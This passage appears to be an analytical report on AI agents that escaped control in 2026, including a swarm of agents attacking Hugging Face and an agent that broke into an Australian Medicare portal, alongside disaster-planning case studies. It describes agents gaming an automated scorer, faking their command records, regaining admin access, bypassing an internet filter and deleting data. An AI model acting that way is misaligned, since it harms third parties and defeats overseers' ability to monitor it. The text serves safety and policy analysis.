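OpenAI invited the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

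The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, copied four private code repositories, and went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to cyber evaluations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

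### What the agents were after

Early accounts said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR drew a different conclusion from the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, says the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task within four hours, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the scorer to help them fool it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check.

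METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because agents that already have the answers gain little from stealing them, but it is still uncertain. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and said these tools were often unreliable. Some agents may also have been looking for solutions.

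Both reports agree on what triggered the agents' behavior. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be very persistent, and it didn't give up on impossible tasks. During training, it had sometimes been rewarded for getting around restrictions.

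The agents also faked some of their records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, but the same method would affect records that people read. Evaluators worried about sandbagging have the same problem, since their evidence comes from the system they are examining.

### Detection and containment

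OpenAI connected its tests with the attack nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. On 17 July, before it made that connection, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data.

Within hours of understanding the problem on 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. By then, agents using a different internal model had found material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

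This was a loss of control in the sense used here, because the agents acted outside human oversight and OpenAI could not easily reverse their actions. But METR's account contains no sign that the agents fought off attempts to stop them. Most of the attack ended when the agents' runs finished and Hugging Face cut off their access, and nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop the attack for most of its duration.

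OpenAI says its ordinary safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In early experiments, its product settings cut the agents' tendency to break into systems more than 100-fold. That is encouraging for customers, but developers run their most revealing tests with those safeguards off.

### Other escapes from tests

*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had disclosed four incidents by September. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

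Anthropic's testers had connected these models to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. Ordinary setup errors like this make less gripping stories than escapes, but they may happen more often.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured something closer to a frequency. Its researchers found that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (Cross, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten in 122 is about 8%, but with so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 4.5% to 14%. At the observed rate, the chance of at least one unauthorized action in 50 such runs would be 98.6%.

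This weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because analysts can now count cases of the early steps in a loss-of-control scenario, such as an agent leaving its test environment. They still have no cases of the later steps, in which AI systems stay out of control and cause a catastrophe, so the extinction estimates are no better founded than before.

Other counts are harder to interpret. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. No court has tested the allegation, and IBTimes UK points out that, even if true, it would not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term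 Resilience, a British research organization, counted an average of 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, but people report more incidents when the subject is in the news.

### What people had foreseen

OpenAI's 2025 framework already listed models that carry out long operations without human direction and models that undermine their safeguards. AI researchers had also known for years about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. A planner who knew about these behaviors would have recognized much of what happened in July.

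The scale of the attack and the agents' cooperation surprised even specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that before she joined METR's investigation, she had expected a few agents that had broken out separately to search for answer keys, perhaps leaving each other the occasional note. She had not expected hundreds of them to organize research projects, take risks with their own tasks to help the group, or work so hard at changing their records. According to Platformer, Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose".

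| Event | Scenario on the list beforehand | What the list missed or the event did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | AI carries out most of a cyberattack | Harm on a catastrophic scale |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | A model acts for a long time without direction and undermines safeguards | Hundreds of separate agents cooperating to pass a test |
| Anthropic's incidents, 2026 | A model acts outside its developer's control | Testers connecting it to the internet by mistake |

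The match looks better in hindsight because the listed scenarios were broad. "A model undermines its safeguards" would fit almost any escape. A fairer test of a scenario is whether it led anyone to prepare for what happened, as a scenario about suicide hijackings could have led analysts to watch flight schools. OpenAI had thought of unauthorized internet access and built controls against it, but had underestimated how good its models would be at getting past them.

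OpenAI calls the breach "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Each has an obvious interest in saying so. The breach resembles Perrow's account of Three Mile Island in that impossible tasks, a persistent model, a shared service and missing safeguards combined in a way nobody had planned for.

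But OpenAI had more warning than the operators at Three Mile Island. By 6 July its staff knew that agents had taken over the shared service. They closed the routes they had found, but agents reached the internet by another route within two days of the tests restarting. Schneier's point about attackers who switch targets applies here. Blocking particular routes was much less useful than noticing that the agents were looking for a way out and stopping the test.

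The warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, and an alert like the one on 27 June could easily be missed among so many. The takeover that staff confirmed on 5 July was much harder to overlook. It made another escape foreseeable, though not an attack by 700 agents.

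### Forecasts since the breach

Cotra thinks the breach was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She also thinks AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months of August 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm with similar behaviour could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

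Both forecasts have dates, so people can later check at least whether such operations or swarms have appeared. Cotra's "halfway" is harder to assess, because it depends on which route to a takeover she has in mind and how difficult the remaining steps are. One reader replied that the agents may have just been trying very hard to finish their task, and that talking to each other and hiding information helped them do so. This fits METR's findings but is only partly reassuring, because an agent can do serious damage without having a grand ambition.

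Few people would have listed the kind of incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November as an AI threat scenario. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

The breach has also made people quicker to suspect AI when something else goes wrong. In November, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the FAA's problem to a router installation. JPMorgan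 Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

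## Disaster plans that cannot work and why organisations write them

A planner can pick the right catastrophe to prepare for and still write a plan that cannot work. Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" and studied about a dozen of them in *Mission Improbable* (1999). The phrase came to him in Alaska in 1989, while he was studying the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He recalls in University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that the small port of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

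Clarke argues that organizations write fantasy documents when they have to plan for something they have never dealt with. An electricity company often restores power after storms but rarely faces a nuclear accident. As Guillén (2001) explains in a review of Clarke's book, such a company bases its nuclear plan on its storm plan. The comparison makes the accident look like a larger version of a familiar problem and turns something nobody understands into a risk people can accept. The planners then assume they will have whatever equipment and cooperation the plan requires.

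Organisations write unworkable disaster plans mainly for outsiders, such as regulators and neighbours, who need reassurance before they will let a dangerous business operate. Clarke says the plans come out of disputes among companies, government agencies, courts, protesters and the press, rather than from a few executives trying to fool everyone, and that some of their writers believe them.

### Oil in Prince William Sound

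Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which represented seven oil companies, was responsible for the first response. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares Alyeska's 1987 plan with what happened. The plan had 248 pages, mostly maps and lists of equipment.

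Alyeska's plan contained scenarios for spills of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels. The company included the larger one because state regulators insisted, gave it about two pages, and called it highly unlikely.

| | Alyeska's large scenario | The actual spill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200,000 barrels | 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Low seas and a 5-knot wind | Calm for two days, then 70 mph winds |
| Floating barriers (booms) | On site within 5 hours | Around the ship after at least 35 hours |
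| Chemicals to break up the oil | Enough, arriving by air | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Coordination | No confusion | Officials unsure who was in charge |

Alyeska expected crews to recover half of the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore. Clarke later said that nobody had ever recovered even 20% of a spill on open water. Oil companies had succeeded with small spills in sheltered water, and their planners applied the same assumptions to a large one. (In his 2010 essay Clarke makes the large scenario look even more optimistic than it was, by quoting recovery figures that belong to the 4,000-barrel one.)

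Clarke objects most to the scenarios' assumption of fair weather, but the response failed even though the weather was good for the first two days. Workers had unloaded the boom from Alyeska's only response barge, and reloading it delayed the barge by ten hours. The company had less than 1% of the chemicals it needed. Anyone could have found these problems by checking the barge and the warehouse, without imagining a storm. Clarke doubts, though, that any amount of boom could have contained so much oil.

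Exxon's shipping company called the Exxon Valdez spill "worse than our worst-case scenarios". But the spill was only 30% larger than one Alyeska had described in its plan, so listing the scenario had done very little good. A regulator who requires a company to consider the worst case may get two pages that the company doesn't take seriously.

Clarke blames what he calls a disqualification heuristic, a habit of dismissing evidence of danger and paying attention to evidence of safety. Twelve years without a catastrophic spill had reassured officials, but that record was weak evidence that the system was safe. If the chance of such a spill was 5% a year, there was a 54% chance of going 12 years without one, and a 79% chance of at least one during the 30 years that Alyeska expected the terminal to operate.

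### Evacuating Long Island

The Long Island Lighting Company built a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, and needed an emergency plan before it could get an operating licence. Officials in Suffolk County, where the plant stood, believed evacuating Long Island would be impossible and refused to take part. According to the General Accounting Office's *Emergency Planning* (1986), the company then wrote its own plan, and the first federal review found 34 inadequacies.

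The company planned to have its own employees and contractors, instead of police and county officials, sound sirens, drive buses, direct traffic and clear accidents off the roads. A state court ruled that the company had no legal authority to direct traffic or sound the sirens. The company also had to assume that emergency workers would report for duty instead of going home to look after their families. The sociologist Kai Erikson presented surveys of volunteer firemen and school-bus drivers on this question in *Direct Testimony of Dr. Kai T. Erikson on Behalf of Suffolk County*.

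On 13 February 1986 FEMA tested the plan. The employees knew the date in advance, and nobody sounded the sirens, but the evaluators introduced two surprises. At 10:40 they handed a coordinator a note saying that a gravel truck and three cars were blocking a road. He tried to confirm the report, then passed it on without mentioning the cars. The company began rerouting traffic 100 minutes after the note, and only after FEMA had intervened. It sent one tow truck, which was too small for the loaded gravel truck.

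The evaluators also reported an overturned fuel truck at 11:04, and a road crew did not reach it until 14:10. The company's witnesses had predicted only four minor accidents in the whole evacuation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FEMA Post Exercise Report for Shoreham Emergency Exercise of February 13, 1986* (1986) also describes a bus driver who took more than two hours to get from a staging area to his pickup point, and another who went to the wrong place.

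FEMA's regional director wanted to say in the report that, without the state and county, his agency could give no reasonable assurance of public safety. FEMA's national director had the sentence removed, and the regional director resigned. Two years later, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing board found "fundamental flaws", mostly in communications, and ruled in its *Initial Decision* (1988) that the plant could not get a full-power licence until the company corrected them.

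Shoreham never went into commercial operation, so nobody had to carry out the plan. The exercise is good evidence that the company could not have managed an evacuation alone. It is weaker evidence that an evacuation was impossible, because the county opposed the plant and had withheld the police and officials who would normally run one.

### Mail after a nuclear war

The United States has never had to carry out its plans for surviving a nuclear war. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993) describes how officials were preparing the public for a Soviet attack by the late 1940s. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the government planned to move more than 100 million people from likely targets to the countryside over several days, which it called "crisis relocation". *The Last Picture Show* (Zuckerman, 1982) describes a 27-minute animated film about protection from nuclear attack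 that the government intended to show on television if an attack seemed likely.

Planners treated the war like a very large hurricane, with time to evacuate beforehand and working towns to receive people. But a Soviet missile could arrive in about half an hour. An enemy who saw the evacuation might also attack sooner, or aim at the places where people were going.

The Postal Service had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. It covered the chain of command, replacements for officials who died, and available transport. When members of Congress examined the plan in the early 1980s, they asked which survivors would be writing letters or paying bills, and who would be left to receive the mail.

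The Postal Service was applying its experience of ordinary disasters, after which most senders and recipients are still alive and the banks still work. Parts of civil defence made more sense, because staying indoors to avoid radioactive dust could have saved many people outside the blast areas, especially in a limited attack. Clarke's criticism is strongest against officials who suggested that the country could return to something like normal life after a full-scale war.

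### BP in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil began pouring from a BP well about a mile under the Gulf of Mexico. BP's response plan listed walruses among the animals a Gulf spill might harm, presumably because somebody had copied the list from an Arctic plan. It also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, several years before the government approved the plan.

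These mistakes show that nobody had read the plan carefully, but BP could have corrected them all and still failed to clean up the oil. More seriously, BP claimed it could respond to a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, but it could not cope with the actual spill, which peaked at about 60,000.

Clarke told Grist in May 2010 that there were no success stories on the open ocean, and that the Interior Department had accepted BP's assurance that it was ready. He once gave a talk on fantasy documents to people from the oil industry and its regulators. Afterwards, a man came up to him outside and quietly agreed, but added that "we kind of have to pretend" a big spill can be dealt with.

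As in Alaska, the company had imagined a big enough spill but had no realistic way of dealing with one. BP's written worst case was about four times the actual flow. In his 2010 essay, Clarke had instead suspected that BP had never modelled anything close to a worst case and had assumed shallow-water methods would work in deep water, though he admitted that he lacked definitive details.

Clarke predicted that crews would recover less than 20% of the oil. Government scientists later estimated that skimmers collected about 3% and burning removed about 5%. Clarke was right about cleanup at sea, but pipes at the well captured another 17% before it reached open water, more than skimming and burning combined. Engineers had to develop much of this capture equipment while the oil was spilling, and they took 87 days to stop the flow. An underwater well in the Gulf had leaked for nearly ten months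 from 1979, so the oil industry had good reason to develop the equipment earlier.

### Why a useless plan can do harm

Guillén complains that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents make any difference. Clarke sometimes suggests that organizations ignore them, but elsewhere says that people become less watchful because they believe someone has a plan. Guillén suspects that the second is right.

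Alyeska's history gives him some support. The company once had a team that worked only on oil spills, but by the early 1980s it had become so confident that it gave the team's members other main duties.

A fantasy document can also lead a government to approve something it should have refused. Suppose an oil terminal has a 5% chance each year of a spill that would cause $5 billion in damage, an expected harm of $250 million a year. If the government believes that crews will recover 65% of the oil, and that this prevents 65% of the damage, it will put the expected harm at $87.5 million a year. A terminal that brings in $150 million a year would then seem worth approving. If crews can really recover only 10%, the expected harm is $225 million a year, and the government should have refused the terminal or asked for safer ships.

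It would be a serious mistake for a probabilistic planner, as well as for Clarke, to accept a response plan without checking it. The planner would still get the wrong answer, however carefully they had estimated the chance of a disaster.

### Five questions for any plan

The cases suggest five questions that a regulator or a member of the public could ask about any disaster plan, including one for an AI catastrophe.

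| Question | What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Is there relevant experience? | Real responses of the same kind and size | Oil crews had dealt with small spills in sheltered water |
| Do the resources exist? | Staff, equipment and legal powers compared with the need | Alyeska had under 1% of the chemicals it needed |
| Have people rehearsed it realistically? | Surprises, and a real chance of failing | Two blocked roads caused long delays at Shoreham |
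| Who bears the cost if it fails? | Planners who would suffer too, or independent checks | Alaska's fishers lost much of their salmon harvest |
| Does it name the conditions under which it would not work? | Stated limits, such as a wind speed | Alyeska described only good weather |

The question about resources is usually the easiest to check, and a bad answer is enough to reject a plan. Lack of experience is a weaker reason to reject one, because somebody has to respond to a disaster for the first time, and the planners can compensate by testing more.

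Rehearsals can be misleading if they go too smoothly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* describes operators who practised on a simulator before a test. They did the steps correctly, so nobody found out whether the colleagues checking their work would notice a mistake. Some of the operators then missed the real test, and their replacements did it without having practised.

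Knowing who would be harmed if a plan failed can suggest how hard the planners have tried to find out whether it will work, but not whether it will. Clarke thinks airlines and much of the chemical industry plan well. Airline staff can report dangers anonymously, and Clarke repeats Perrow's remark that powerful people fly all the time. (Perrow was not neutral about Shoreham; he testified for the county in 1986.) The Exxon Valdez spill did some of its worst damage to two Native communities, who had no part in writing Alyeska's plan and could no longer hunt and fish for food after the spill.

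Companies have a reason not to name the conditions under which their plans would fail, since opponents would use the admission against them. Clarke thinks society would be safer if companies named those conditions anyway. He accepts that people might still want the oil after an honest discussion, perhaps with higher fees for the places at risk.

### The case for planning anyway

Many emergency planners say that writing a plan matters more than the document itself. The U.S. Marine Corps' *The Nature of Planning* similarly describes planning as a continuing process in which each step gives people a new understanding of the situation, from which they can plan again. People who have planned together know whom to call and what the others can do, even if the disaster is different from the one they discussed.

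This is a good reason to plan, but only if the people who will respond do the planning. The Shoreham company planned without the county's police. In Alaska, at least five spill plans covered more than a dozen organizations, but officials still spent the first days after the spill working out who should do what. One person close to the case compared them to a pilot who loses an engine and radios the head of the airline for instructions.

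Local fishers did better without a plan. After Exxon and the state failed to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, people from Cordova and other fishing villages pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out. But they had to protect only one bay, which was much easier than recovering 260,000 barrels from the open sea.

Nobody can prove in advance that a plan for an untried disaster will work, and Clarke's critics can also raise this as an objection. But people can often show that part of a plan won't work, as FEMA did at Shoreham without waiting for a nuclear accident.

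The Shoreham company argued that problems it could easily fix with more training or equipment should not count as fundamental flaws. It had a point, because the purpose of an exercise is to find mistakes, and planners who lose a licence over them will want easier exercises. The licensing board replied that the public was unprotected until the company fixed the problems, however easy that might be. A regulator could meet both concerns by letting a company fail an exercise without penalty, as long as it passes a later one before the plant opens.

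Clarke chose most of his cases because the plans were bad, so they don't show how often plans fail. Guillén notes that the book also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

Sioux City, Iowa, had a disaster plan that worked. In 1987 the local emergency services rehearsed the crash of a wide-body jet, although planes of that kind did not routinely use the city's airport. On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines wide-body jet with 296 people on board lost its hydraulic controls and crashed while trying to land there. Firefighters and ambulances were waiting, and 184 people survived. The crew's skill and some luck also saved lives, because the pilots gave the airport time to prepare and members of the Air National Guard happened to be on duty there.

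The Sioux City planners had prepared for an unlikely event, as Clarke would want. But they had relevant experience, because putting out fires and treating the injured are much the same after a large crash as after a small one. They also had the vehicles and hospitals they needed, and had practised. Planners can reasonably base a plan on a familiar disaster when the same methods will work in the new one.

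### When the lessons are a fantasy too

After a disaster, officials usually promise to learn from it. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that the reports they write are often fantasy documents too, written mainly to prove that someone has done something. Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, found that emergency services can identify lessons fairly easily but often repeat the same mistakes.

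Birkland argues in an article for The Society Pages that Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after 9/11 without any real analysis of what had gone wrong. He also argues that the White House report on Hurricane Katrina made no serious attempt to find out what went wrong there. People also use a disaster to promote what they already wanted, as when engineers recommend more spending on infrastructure.

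His good example is the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003. Investigators traced the accident to foam that fell from the fuel tank and damaged a wing. NASA then required much closer inspections of the heat shield and took steps to stop debris from damaging the wings.

Birkland admits that it is hard to test whether anyone has learned from a rare disaster, which also makes it hard to show that a particular report is a fantasy. Engineers may recommend more spending on levees because building levees is their business, and still be right that the levees are too weak. It is easier to judge a report by whether it led to a change that outsiders can check.

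After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress required new oil tankers to have double hulls, which an inspector can confirm by looking at the ship. Double hulls make a spill less likely, so they are useful even if nobody can clean up a spill. But 20 years later, when the government approved BP's plan for the Gulf, it was still accepting promises to clean up enormous spills at sea.

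## Whether AI catastrophe response plans could work

Most AI safety plans are about preventing a catastrophe. Plans for responding when prevention fails are fewer and newer. They consist mainly of developers' promises to stop work on a dangerous model, legal duties to report incidents, and government guidance on responding to them. In 2026, developers and officials had to deal with several AI systems that acted outside their control. These incidents provide some evidence about how the plans perform, though none did much damage.

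*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of how ready the US government was for AI emergencies, examined three scenarios, including loss of control. It drew on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come.

### Promises to stop

A developer that finds a model too dangerous can stop training it, refuse to release it or withdraw it from customers. Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment when the required safeguards are missing, and name who decides.

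Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, the least careful developers will have the most advanced models. But a promise with this exception is weakest in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic does at least name a condition under which it would not pause, whereas Alyeska's oil-spill plan covered only good weather.

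A promise to stop at a threshold also depends on the developer knowing that its model has reached it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot establish an upper limit on its ability. A developer could therefore pass the threshold without realizing it and continue development in good faith.

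### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

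OpenAI paused training again in September because an agent in training had got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Pause | What came before it | Written plan or improvised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops work on Astra that falls short of a new security standard (7 August) | It could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | Mostly written, since its framework requires safeguards during development at that level |
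| OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delays its largest run | The Hugging Face breach | Apparently improvised |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models' breaches of outside organizations | Apparently improvised |
| OpenAI pauses all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | The agent that got past the filter | Apparently improvised |

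OpenAI's published framework sets thresholds for what a model can do but has no rule about how long to stop training after agents escape from a test. Either company may have followed unpublished internal procedures.

The pauses show that developers can stop, at least briefly, and Anthropic did so without a pledge. But the companies chose what to pause and when to start again. None of them is yet known to have stopped for a year while a rival overtook it, a situation that Anthropic's old pledge covered but its new policy doesn't.

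### How soon developers must report

Reporting an incident doesn't end it, but other people can't help until they know. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main deadlines in Europe and the United States:

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
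| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, not yet in force | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay. Governments also have experience with reporting duties. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time.

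A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a two-day reporting deadline is of little use if discovery takes two months. OpenAI took nearly that long to discover an incident involving an Australian government website.

### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website where Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme, publishes statistics.

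The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from them, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
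| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate the incident "low" in impact, tell the national signals agency and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers hear about it |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |

The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

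TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's email and says OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. So 54 days passed before OpenAI knew, and another 30 before it told anyone in Australia. A rule giving developers five days from discovery would have shortened Services Australia's wait by 25 days, to 59. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days.

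OpenAI attributed the second part to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that its response "was not good enough". He believes a company should tell people early, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written.

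Both sides seem to have followed ordinary cybersecurity practice. OpenAI reported the breach as an outside researcher would report a bug. Services Australia's staff confirmed that the flaw was real before they told the minister's office, which is sensible when most tip-offs are false alarms. Their routine had no obvious step for an intrusion by a company's AI system.

The officials improvised that part. On 19 September someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute, and suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised". The officials also worried about publicity, and Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to announce the breach without mutual agreement. A government may want quick reports from developers but not quick public announcements.

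Auditors had warned Services Australia about its planning. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* describes an audit that found the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective" and said it was not well placed to keep running or recover after a major breach. Having a plan was evidently much easier than being ready, since ANAO, the national audit office, noted in the same audit that 82% of the federal bodies in a government survey said they had an incident response plan.

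### Detection, escalation and containment

A year before the Medicare breach, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in how governments and developers would handle a loss of control over AI. Their report for RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found gaps at each stage of a response.

Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. People disagreed about which abilities would make loss of control possible and which warning signs to look for. A model might behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone can modify an open model without its developer watching.

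Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should be escalated to an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough to contain an AI system, especially if it had taken control of many computers before anyone noticed.

The events of 2026 fit the first two findings well. OpenAI took nine days to connect its tests with the attack on Hugging Face, and two weeks before the attack its staff had advised that a suspicious test could continue. The third finding is harder to judge because the agents didn't fight to stay in control once people started shutting them down.

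Detection is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its agents, using around 7,000 specialized chips. At that rate, a year's search would cost more than $180 million. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about incidents. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, so its incidents could go unreported without anyone breaking a reporting rule.

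On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test advanced AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. They also define a near-miss, so that staff can report a problem before it becomes an incident.

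This definition helps with the disagreement Somani and colleagues found, but it doesn't establish when to raise the alarm. The Medicare breach would probably count as a control incident, and so might an agent that sends one email it shouldn't. The agencies therefore recommend severity scores, which each organization applies itself. For the hardest cases, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in order, and tests them on real incidents. Its premise is that countries have to hear about an incident early enough to help contain it.

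The agencies' practical advice on containment is that developers should give AI agents as little access as possible, run them on computers that are discarded after one task, and be able to cut an agent off quickly. The agencies also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup, a risk OpenAI underestimated before the Hugging Face breach.

### China's emergency system

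China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, so at a minimum some official has to consider it.

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

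In a paper first published in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues say they think the system needs more detail on catastrophes. They say China's existing rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They propose that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain frontier safety frameworks.

Their proposal covers only the first two phases. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. A developer could follow all of it and still not know whom to call after a model had escaped. That is not a fault in a paper about prevention, but the words "emergency preparedness" in its title could lead readers to expect a response plan too.

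China's experience with floods and earthquakes would help with moving people and supplies. It would help less with finding the AI system, because the system, unlike an earthquake, could hide or copy itself to another province. Clarke found a similarly stretched comparison in American plans that treated nuclear war as a very large hurricane.

### RAND's robot insurgency

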